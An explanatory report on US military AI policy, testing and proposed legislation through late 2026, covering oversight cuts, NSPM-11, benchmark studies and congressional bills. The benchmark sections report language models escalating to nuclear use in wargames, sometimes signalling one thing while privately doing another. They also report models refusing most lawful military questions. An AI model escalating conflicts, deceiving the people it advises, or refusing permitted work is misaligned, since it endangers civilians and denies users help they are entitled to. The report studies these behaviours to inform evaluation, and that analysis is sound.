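The European army in the example is in a different position, because every EU member state has ratified the protocol. The words "means or method of warfare" could cover a program that ranks targets, so an army that uses one to plan strikes would be wise to review it. But states disagree on how far the phrase extends, and few publish their reviews, so a family whose house was hit usually could not find out whether a lawyer had examined the software.

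### Cuts to the office that oversees testing

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's sponsors would judge how it performed in realistic conditions. The armed services run most of the tests. DOT&E approves the plans for major programmes, evaluates the results and reports them to Congress. Directive 3000.09 also makes DOT&E responsible for the standards for testing autonomous weapons and for deciding what data the services collect after fielding them.

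In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from about 94 people to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive. He expected to save more than $300 million a year and argued that much of the office's work was redundant or not required by law.

The services have their own test organisations, so the cut did not end operational testing. But those organisations belong to the services that want the weapons, so their testers face the same pressure as the official who reviewed NGC2. DOT&E was the main independent check, and it lost half its staff while the number of AI systems was growing. These systems are also hard to test. A tester can fire a shell at known ranges and chart the results, but a language model may answer the same question differently when someone changes a few words.

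### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth went further in the AI strategy he signed on 9 January 2026, which also introduced the "any lawful use" clause. The Department of War (2026) memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the Pentagon must remove "blockers" to rapid experiments and fielding. A Barrier Removal Board, set up by the research chief, meets monthly and may waive any requirement not in a statute.

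The board cannot abolish DOT&E, waive the operational tests that federal law requires for major weapons, or suspend the law of war. Directive 3000.09, however, is policy, not law. It lets only the deputy secretary waive senior review, and only for urgent need. The strategy sets no such condition on the board and does not mention the directive, so the board's power over those reviews is unclear.

The research chief now has several roles with competing aims. He oversees standards for developmental tests, reviews autonomous weapons before development, and runs the board that removes barriers. Since August 2025 he has also supervised the Pentagon's chief AI office, which used to report to the deputy secretary. Combining these roles could help him fix slow procedures without weakening the tests, but it could also lead him to waive a test his own staff designed because that was the quickest way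 to meet a deadline.

In the strategy's most quoted sentence, Hegseth asks the military to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues what its makers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and he may partly have meant agreement between Pentagon offices. If he meant the behaviour of AI, the sentence is hard to reconcile with a directive whose purpose is to prevent weapons from attacking targets their operators did not intend.

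Two other instructions may affect testing more. The strategy requires the chief AI office to arrange for the newest commercial models to reach the military within 30 days of public release. That is reasonable for a model that handles travel forms, but for targeting it is enough time only if testers have a large set of realistic cases ready before the model arrives. The strategy also requires monthly reports on how fast the main projects deploy AI, along with measures of its use and its effect on missions, but none of the measures it names counts errors or harm to civilians.

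Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* interprets the strategy as a sign that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. The memo supports this interpretation because it orders the chief AI office to align all existing AI guidance with it.

### NSPM-11 and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25, President Biden's memorandum of October 2024, and the guidance issued under it. That guidance had banned some uses of AI, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required agencies to assess and test high-impact uses first. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) finds that the new memorandum keeps the language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops the layers of review before deployment.

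NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to use AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and briefly defines these terms. Within 120 days, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to propose standard testing methods to the White House, which could allow publication "where appropriate". The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. An army and a supplier could use shared testing methods to compare models before choosing one, but the memorandum sets no minimum level of performance for models.

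Another provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This grew out of the dispute with Anthropic, but it also makes sense as a safety rule, since an army should not unknowingly use a different version of a model from the one it tested. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which could discourage a lab from raising objections.

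Commentators disagree about the overall direction. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, regards the testing language as a turn towards caution. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), calls the memorandum's references to civil liberties "lip service". The text gives some support to both views. The memorandum endorses testing more clearly than Hegseth's strategy did, but it removes specific duties and leaves the Pentagon to write their replacements.

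The most important replacement is the update to Directive 3000.09. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. By early December, no new version seems to have been made public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

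Predictions about the update therefore remain guesses. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warned that the update could radically change American policy on AI in war. Small Wars Journal expected a milder change, with looser rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems and continued human control over lethal ones. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. The confusion matters because the label determines whether a weapon needs senior approval.

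### The June order and the October contract guidance

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump issued an executive order on reviewing frontier models before release. Klare explains that the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to qualify, and developers may then submit them for independent government review. The order followed concern that Anthropic's Mythos and similar models could help hackers. It also calls for a clearing house where government and industry can share information about software flaws and repair them.

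The reviews could indirectly help the military, because a flaw found in a public model may also exist in the Pentagon's copy. But they are voluntary and happen before public release, so they need not cover a version made only for classified work. They also examine the model by itself, so a reviewer testing whether it could help someone hack a power grid would have no reason to check how it handles old intelligence reports.

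In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract guidance based on Trump's order against "woke AI". MeriTalk reports that the guidance covers two principles, "ideological neutrality" and "truth-seeking". Suppliers of language models may have to provide their usage policies, technical documents and a way to report bad answers. For riskier uses, officials can also ask about training, evaluations and safeguards. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an answer may have broken the rules.

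Under the second principle, models should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty, which is relevant to targeting. A model that confidently reported rocket launchers at a lorry depot because of an old report would arguably violate both requirements. The Army could send its supplier a notice, but the supplier would have three weeks to answer, and the strike would be long over by then. The guidance lets officials ask for evaluations, but neither it nor the June order requires a test of the model in military use.

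The Pentagon has written stricter rules for AI-assisted software development. An instruction in force since September treats AI-written code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-written change to functions that affect safety or security, and teams must record which models they used. A similar instruction for target recommendations could require the program to log its sources and an officer to check the main ones, which would fill much of the gap that Directive 3000.09 leaves.

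### How the British rules differ

Britain's Ministry of Defence covers more kinds of AI in a single rule, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024. It applies to AI across the ministry and the armed forces, from office tools to weapons. Teams must consider ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life, and the main branches of defence appoint senior officers responsible for AI. The target-ranking program would come under these rules even though it cannot fire a weapon.

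Britain has also ratified Additional Protocol I, a treaty that requires it to review new weapons. A minister can change the ministry's AI policy, but an internal instruction cannot end that treaty duty.

In other ways, JSP 936 shares the weaknesses of the American rules. It is internal policy, it applies to suppliers such as Palantir mainly through their contracts, and the public rarely sees the resulting assessments. The American directive is narrower in scope than JSP 936 but stricter about the weapons it covers, because it names the officials who must approve them and lists what those officials must verify.

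### The argument for speed

Hegseth argues for moving faster because an army can lose lives by waiting. If an enemy changes its drones every few weeks, a defence that takes two years to approve may be useless by the time it arrives. Older weapons also kill civilians by mistake, so delaying a more accurate one can lead to more civilian deaths. Some delays also have little to do with safety, such as when one office takes months to approve a network connection that another has already checked.

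The Pentagon applies this reasoning to autonomous weapons in its newest plans. On 30 September Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which aims to create an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The project's leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military buys in large numbers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* also quotes their promise that no system would be "declared ready on paper".

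Tests with known answers are much better than combat at counting how often a program strikes the wrong target, and they do it without killing anyone. Combat does reveal some problems that tests miss, such as an unfamiliar form of jamming or a screen that soldiers cannot read in sunlight. But although troops usually notice when a drone fails to explode, they may never learn that the vehicle they destroyed was a lorry and not a launcher. It can take a formal investigation to establish what happened in one strike. The Pentagon opened one after a strike killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, but it could hardly do the same for each of a thousand targets a day.

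Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that safety and military usefulness do not compete. He told Military Times that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because good testing shows operators what a system can and cannot do. The Pentagon made a similar argument in its 2022 plan, that people adopt AI faster when they trust it. These arguments are convincing for faults that would also lose battles, such as a drone that attacks its own side. They are less convincing for harm to civilians, which a commander might accept in exchange for speed. To prevent that harm, an army needs a firm rule as well as an interest in effectiveness.

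Much of the conflict between speed and testing comes from how the Pentagon has organised the work. Once testers have built a few thousand fictional battlefield scenarios, they could run a new language model through them in a day or two. Live trials of an autonomous weapon would still take longer, but more staff and a dedicated test range would shorten the wait. With half as many people at DOT&E, an urgent programme is more likely to have to either wait for a proper test or ask the board for a waiver.

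## Tests of language models for military use

A library of invented battlefield scenarios would make testing faster, but testers would still have to decide what to measure. Researchers have published tests of how readily language models escalate a crisis, how often they refuse soldiers' questions and how well they know the law of war. Each could be useful to an army, but a model could do well on all of them and still wrongly put a lorry depot at the top of a target list. Whether a targeting program is safe depends on how often it fails in a particular use and how many failures people are willing to accept.

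### Nuclear crisis games

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran wargames in which language models, now several generations old, acted for invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and that in rare cases an arms race ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

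On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

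| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of a strategic strike or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may overstate actual use, because a threat to strike the enemy's homeland ranks above tactical use on Payne's scale. A model that only made such a threat could still count as having passed the tactical level.

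The last column includes the effects of accidents, which were built into the game. A nuclear action had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming one up to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. In one game it had chosen a final warning, and in the other a series of strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

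GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Even so, testing GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have made it seem much more restrained than it was in the games with one.

No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. The rules may partly explain this, because the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The briefings also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and very tolerant of risk. A model may have escalated because it was playing to win and staying in character, whereas a real leader would face the consequences. Payne points out that the three models behaved very differently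 with the same briefings, so the briefings alone cannot account for the results. But he did not test whether the models would have escalated as much under rules that rewarded compromise.

### A benchmark with much less nuclear use

Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and the data company Scale AI, wrote 151 short scenarios, half of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend one option from a fixed set. They varied the country the model was advising and added sentences, such as one saying that the country's survival was at stake. This produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

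In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers, and 58% of its answers recommended no escalation.

This figure is far below Payne's 95% partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of the games would have included nuclear use. The rest of the difference probably comes from the games themselves, in which each side could provoke the other and escalation could bring victory.

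The benchmark's most useful finding for an army may be that the models often contradicted themselves. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, although only the order of the options had changed. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore receive different advice.

Recommendations also varied by country, and seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could be a prejudice from the training data or a reasonable view of North Korea's position, and the benchmark cannot distinguish the two. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examined whether a language's cultural associations could make models more restrained. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A test in English may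 therefore be a poor guide to how a model would advise an army that works in another language.

Neither experiment tested a system that an army uses. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues say their multiple-choice format is not meant to reproduce real use. A military product would add classified intelligence, its own instructions and limits on what the model can recommend. Officers could also reject its advice, although a fluent argument for escalation might persuade some of them. An army therefore cannot use the experiments to estimate how likely its own system is to make a crisis worse. The results are still good reason for an army to repeat each question many times, vary the time pressure and test the exact version it plans to use.

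### When a refusal is a failure

A user might ask a chatbot how insurgents usually hide roadside bombs. The company that runs a public chatbot cannot tell whether the user is a bomb-disposal technician or a would-be bomber. Refusing is often a sensible safeguard, because it delays the technician only a little and may stop the bomber. On a military network, the army knows who the user is and why he needs to know, and the same refusal could leave a patrol without information it needs to stay alive.

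*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tests how often language models refuse to answer military questions. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask. The researchers put these questions to 31 public models and three military ones. They separated outright refusals from vague or evasive answers, blank replies and cases in which the model lacked the information.

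Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused the most questions, at 98.2%. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 33.5% and returned a blank reply to another 12.8%. DeepSeek R1 answered about two-thirds, more than any other public model.

The researchers had asked the veterans for questions that a model might consider unsafe, so these rates do not represent everyday military use. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military language models and stands to gain if ordinary ones look unsuitable, but some of their results are unflattering to the company. One of its models refused 96.7% of the questions, almost the same rate as the OpenAI model it was built on, so training a model on military material does not necessarily stop it from refusing military questions.

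Refusals are much rarer when the questions concern rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a multiple-choice test on American military law and ethics, and none refused more than 1.7% of the questions. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3% of them, compared with 25.8% of the veterans' questions. GPT-5 Mini is not listed among the models that refused any, but it refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions. Johns and colleagues had checked their questions for violent content, while the veterans had written theirs to provoke refusals. A refusal rate is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what the testers asked.

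Both studies treat a refusal as a failure, which is reasonable for lawful questions. But an army should also want a model to refuse some requests, such as one to plan an attack on a village as punishment for helping the enemy. A model that never refused would get a perfect score on FitzGerald and colleagues' test, and it might also help plan that attack. A fairer test would mix lawful and unlawful requests and report how often the model refused the lawful ones and complied with the unlawful ones. The testers would need military lawyers to sort the requests, some of which would be hard to classify.

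### Knowing the law of war

Johns and colleagues built their test from the Pentagon's manual on the law of war, Marine Corps teaching material on rules of engagement, and the US military's ethics regulation. They used language models to turn passages from these texts into 519 questions, and people then checked the questions and answers.

One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with that advantage, and if the attackers take feasible precautions. The wrong answers are that any civilian death makes an attack unlawful and that the law does not protect these civilians at all.

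The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4%, and the worst, Mistral 7B, averaged 81.1%. The models were better at recognising facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values or judging proportionality. Many of the models tested were small or already old when the study appeared, so current models might well do better.

A high score would still be weak evidence that a model gives lawful advice. The question about the 15 civilians requires a model to recall the rule, but not to estimate how many civilians are present or judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive. At the lorry depot, a program that recalled the law perfectly could still recommend an unlawful target because its facts were wrong. Johns and colleagues accept that good results do not show that a model is ready for autonomous use, but they suggest that procurement officers use the test to decide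 which models to admit to secure networks. The test could help officers reject a model that gets the basic rules wrong, but they would need other evidence to approve one.

### Tolerable risk for a defined use

Khlaaf and Myers West, both from the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that the labs' own capability tests have a similar limitation. They compare these tests with safety engineering, the discipline developed for nuclear power, aircraft and other dangerous technologies.

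Safety engineering starts from a defined use. Legislators, regulators and the public decide how much risk they will tolerate in that use. Engineers then work out how the system's faults could hurt people and add protections until the risk falls below the agreed level. They present a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a specific job in specific surroundings.

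Tolerable risk is often expressed as a number. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Engineers also grade systems by safety integrity level, which limits how often a system may fail when it is needed. The limit is 10% of those times at level 1 and 0.01% at level 4.

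AI labs mostly test what a model can do in general, such as whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Khlaaf and Myers West object that no such test can show that a model is safe for choosing targets. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than vehicles in general.

Israeli operations in Gaza illustrate the danger of relying on general tests. According to press reports, the Israeli military used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models are known to be less accurate in Arabic. The reports also describe a program that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, without accounting for phones that were switched off or children who had none. A general test of reasoning would probably not have exposed either problem. Analysts might have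 found the second one quickly if they had begun a hazard analysis by asking how the count could be too low.

Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that if nobody else decides how many wrongful deaths are tolerable, the companies that build the systems will in effect decide for everyone. They believe labs have used talk of an arms race with China and of threats to human existence to win acceptance for lower standards. Their evidence for this is thinner because it is mostly the labs' public statements, and a lab can sincerely worry about extreme risks without wanting weaker tests for weapons.

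They are also too dismissive of general tests. An army needs these as well as safety cases for specific programs, because a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is dangerous in any product, and a safety case for a targeting program would not reveal that danger.

Their refusal to use human performance as a standard is harder to assess. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so a program that makes fewer mistakes than the average officer may still be unsafe. That is a good reason not to accept a program just because it outperforms a tired officer. But a commander has to choose between the methods available, and if the existing targeting staff would strike more civilians than the program, rejecting the program also leads to deaths.

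The hardest step would be agreeing on a tolerable level of risk. The law of war forbids excessive harm to civilians but sets no numerical limit, and few governments would want to publish the number of mistaken strikes they consider acceptable. An army that deploys a targeting program accepts some rate of error, even if nobody has written it down.

### Two programs with the same accuracy

An example with invented numbers shows why an average accuracy score is not enough. A drone films 200 rocket launchers and 9,800 civilian lorries. Two programs sort the 10,000 vehicles, and each makes 100 mistakes.

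| Invented results | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 190 | 110 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 90 |
| Lorries wrongly listed as launchers | 90 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Lorries as a share of the target list | 32% | 8% |

Both programs are 99% accurate, but almost a third of the targets on A's list are lorries. The accuracy figure doesn't show this because lorries are so common. A program that called every vehicle a lorry would be useless but still 98% accurate.

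Which program is better depends on the circumstances. If the launchers are about to fire on a city, the 90 that B misses could kill far more people than A's mistakes would. If the army uses the list only to decide where to send a second drone for a closer look, A's false alarms waste little more than fuel. But if officers order strikes from the list with a few seconds for each target, using A would be reckless.

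B's average error rate can also be misleading. Suppose 100 of the lorries were under tarpaulins at dusk, and all ten of B's false alarms were among them. B wrongly lists about 0.1% of lorries overall, but 10% of covered lorries at dusk. An army that planned evening raids would face an error rate about 100 times the average.

To judge either program, the army would have to specify what it will be used for, set separate limits for missed launchers and wrongly listed lorries, and check that the program stays within both limits in each of the conditions where it will be used. The army would also have to test the program together with its officers, because they may catch many of the mistakes or hardly any.

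### Five criteria for readiness

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose a way to organise such checks. Browne is a US Air Force test pilot and Bailey teaches at the National Intelligence University. The Pentagon rates new technology on a scale of nine readiness levels, from a basic principle to a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey think the scale is a poor fit for AI, because a program can pass a realistic demonstration and then fail when the weather or the enemy's camouflage changes.

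They would add five criteria and require a minimum standard in each. The last column applies them to the invented target-ranking program.

| Criterion | What evaluators ask | An example for the target-ranking program |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the system keep to the commander's goals, the law and the rules of engagement? | It never recommends a site on the no-strike list |
| Justified confidence | Do tests in varied and hostile conditions support trust in it? | Testers know how often it relies on an old report |
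| Governance | Who monitors the system, records changes and can shut it down? | A named officer approves each new version |
| Data readiness | Do the training and test data resemble the intended use? | The video includes depots, bad weather and decoys |
| Human readiness | Do users understand its limits and know when to overrule it? | Officers have practised rejecting bad recommendations |

Tests of a model alone are most likely to miss the last criterion. Officers may trust a program too much or ignore it, and either habit can make a good program useless or dangerous. Browne and Bailey suggest exercises in which officers must show they can use the system properly.

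The proposal leaves the hardest decisions open. It sets no pass marks, and it would let commanders field a system that falls short on one criterion if the need is urgent and they know about the weakness. Browne and Bailey wrote it for single-task systems, not for general-purpose models, whose possible failures are much harder to list. They want an independent team to do the assessment, possibly from the Pentagon's testing offices, but the most independent of those offices has lost half its staff.

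### Secret data, rare events and new versions

The most realistic test data are often secret. A lab without access to them has to test on invented or public material, and an army that has them may be unable to share the results. Browne and Bailey would keep a system's data rating low until evaluators could use the missing data. In the meantime, they might limit the system to environments like those in which evaluators had tested it.

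One advantage of keeping test questions secret is that suppliers cannot train their models on them. FitzGerald and colleagues keep their veterans' questions private but let American service members and civil servants ask to audit them. An army could similarly let cleared outsiders inspect the cases in its targeting tests.

Showing that errors are rare takes many trials. If a program makes no mistakes in a series of independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below three divided by the number of trials. To show that it wrongly lists fewer than one lorry in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake, and would have to repeat them for dusk, snow and each type of decoy. Live exercises cannot provide that many trials. Simulations can provide enough, but only for situations that somebody has thought of, and simulated video may lack the details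 that confuse a program in the field.

Good test results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. A lab might release a language model that reasons better but relies more on written reports, so that the target-ranking program ranks most targets better and lorry depots worse. Browne and Bailey recommend keeping a record of every version and rerunning the tests automatically after each change. The army would also have to keep using the old version until the new one passed, which conflicts with the Pentagon's aim of fielding new models within 30 days of release.

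Performance can also decline without any update, for instance if the enemy starts moving rockets in ordinary lorries, so the army has to keep checking the program in the field.

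## Proposals for binding rules on military AI and its suppliers

No American law specifically requires the Pentagon to find out how often a targeting program is wrong before officers rely on it. Several bills before Congress would come close to requiring this. They mostly impose duties on the Pentagon, and their few duties for suppliers mainly concern spies, stolen models and security flaws. Suppliers have greater responsibilities under human-rights principles, but these are voluntary. In November 2026 the countries negotiating over autonomous weapons gave themselves two more years to draft rules, which may not be binding.

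### The main bills in Congress

Congress has passed a defence authorisation act, which sets Pentagon policy, every year for more than six decades, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might never get a vote on their own. The House of Representatives and the Senate Armed Services Committee have both put AI provisions in their versions for fiscal 2027. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, has introduced a stricter bill, S. 4656. She has also joined Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, on a narrower one, S. 5601, which concerns security at AI suppliers.

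| Proposal | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill | The Pentagon | Human supervision, realistic tests, records of how systems choose targets | The Pentagon's test office | Congress can question officials or withhold money |
| House defence bill | The Pentagon | An updated weapons directive and a programme for reporting AI incidents | The Pentagon | Congress can question officials or withhold money |
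| S. 4656 | The Pentagon, and suppliers of frontier models through their contracts | Senior approval for high-risk uses, limits on autonomous weapons, incident reports | Senior Pentagon officials, who notify Congress | No penalty clause; the Pentagon could use its ordinary contract remedies |
| S. 5601 | AI contractors above two financial thresholds | Reports on security measures and incidents | The Pentagon, which tells Congress about the gravest incidents | Probably ordinary contract remedies |

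### What the Senate committee approved

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) by 18 votes to 9 in June, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Arms Control Today reports that the AI provisions largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. They also include substantial parts of a bill that Senator Mark Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which gives it a better chance of becoming law than bills that only Democrats support.

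The provisions would write the review process in Directive 3000.09 into law, putting it outside the authority of the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board.

The Senate text keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system must also keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

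These rules may cover software that only recommends targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*) that the Pentagon had used many decision-support systems to plan strikes in Iran. In his reading, it would now need "some kind of governance around those too". If he is right, the target-ranking program would have to record that it relied on an old report about the lorry depot. That record would help an investigator after the strike, but it would help the officer only if the program also showed him the report's date during his four minutes.

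The committee would also set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful to record. If an officer in one brigade notices that the depot is harmless and rejects the recommendation, the record could warn every other brigade that uses the program.

Enforcement is the weak point. The committee would make DOT&E, the already shrunken test office, responsible for checking that systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

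The text would also ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not from choosing nuclear targets. Another provision, from a bill by Kelly and the Republican senator Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to assess whether AI erodes skills that troops need. An officer who has never planned a strike without AI may be slow to notice when it is wrong. But the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, and proposes a new command for autonomous systems.

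### The defence bill after the November election

The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, a Senate motion to begin debate had failed by 50 votes to 46, because such motions need 60 votes in favour. Democrats opposed the motion, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited President Trump's military actions involving Iran and the bill's overall cost as reasons, but not AI.

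In mid-October, analysts were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares their sections on Asia. As far as public reports show, by early December the Senate had not passed a version and negotiators had not released a compromise. The AI provisions are therefore still proposals, and nobody outside the talks can say which will be in the final bill.

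The election does not change who votes on the bill until the new Congress meets in January 2027, when any bill that has not become law lapses. Senators would then have to reintroduce S. 4656 and S. 5601, unless negotiators add parts of them to the defence act first.

An AI incident reporting system is probably the proposal most likely to become law, because both chambers' bills include one. The House's programme would track and fix problems from development through to operation (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The Senate's detailed conditions on human control seem less likely to survive. According to Arms Control Today, the House bill would have the Pentagon consider many of the same issues when it updates its directive, but would leave more of the decisions to the Pentagon. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field,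 2026) similarly finds that, across the two bills, the House is friendlier to industry and the Senate is at times more rigid.

The House bill also includes a framework for deploying AI models quickly. If the final act keeps this framework but drops the Senate's testing rules, it could speed up the use of AI without adding many checks.

### Gillibrand's stricter bill

Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, bases its rules on how the military uses AI. Its list of "high-consequence" uses includes recommending targets for lethal operations, so the bill would cover the target-ranking program even though an officer makes the decision.

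An under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each such use in writing. Before signing, the official must ensure that the Pentagon has completed several steps, including:

- realistic tests, where feasible against an enemy who tries to defeat the system;
- a legal review;
- a record of the system's known limits and the ways it can fail;
- logs good enough for a later investigation;
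- monitoring after deployment.

The Pentagon would also have to name the people accountable for each use and give them training, relevant information and the practical ability to stop the system.

For the lorry depot, the bill would be much better than the present rules. Tests could reveal the problem with old reports, and the officer could read about it in the record of limits. But the bill sets no maximum error rate, so an official could approve a program whose target lists were one-third civilian lorries if someone had measured and recorded that figure. The steps also apply only "as appropriate to the application", which could let a hurried official skip some.

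The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a category of high-consequence AI, or up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Because this rule would cover only the first deployment in each category, the Pentagon could arguably report one program for recommending targets and then deploy a second from another supplier without telling the committees.

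The bill's strictest limits are on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon could not develop, buy or use unless an exception applied. One exception covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons and other military objects, but not against people. A drone that hunts for any tank of a particular model would not qualify. To field it, the Pentagon would need Congress to pass a resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the permission would expire after three years.

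The text lists semi-autonomous weapons among its exceptions, and every exception requires a certificate from the defense secretary and 30 days' notice to Congress. Read literally, this would apply to each new homing missile. That much paperwork could distract officials from the weapons that most need their attention. Congress could avoid this by taking semi-autonomous weapons off the list.

S. 4656 would also turn versions of Anthropic's two disputed limits into law for every supplier. It would restrict autonomous weapons and stop the Pentagon from using AI to track, profile or score people in the United States, with exceptions such as specific threats to military personnel. It would also stop the Pentagon from buying commercial data mainly to get around legal protections, a problem Dario Amodei had raised with the Pentagon.

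### What Gillibrand's bill asks of suppliers

A contract clause would require suppliers to report some incidents to the Pentagon. They would have 72 hours to report theft of a model, infiltration by a foreign adversary, a compromised supply chain or tampering with training data. They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by the model that the Pentagon did not already know about.

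The duty covers any company that "develops or provides" a frontier model. "Provides" could include an integrator such as Palantir, but a firm that supplied only a small vision model would probably not be covered. The defense secretary also decides which models count as frontier models, so a secretary who disliked the rule could limit it by counting very few.

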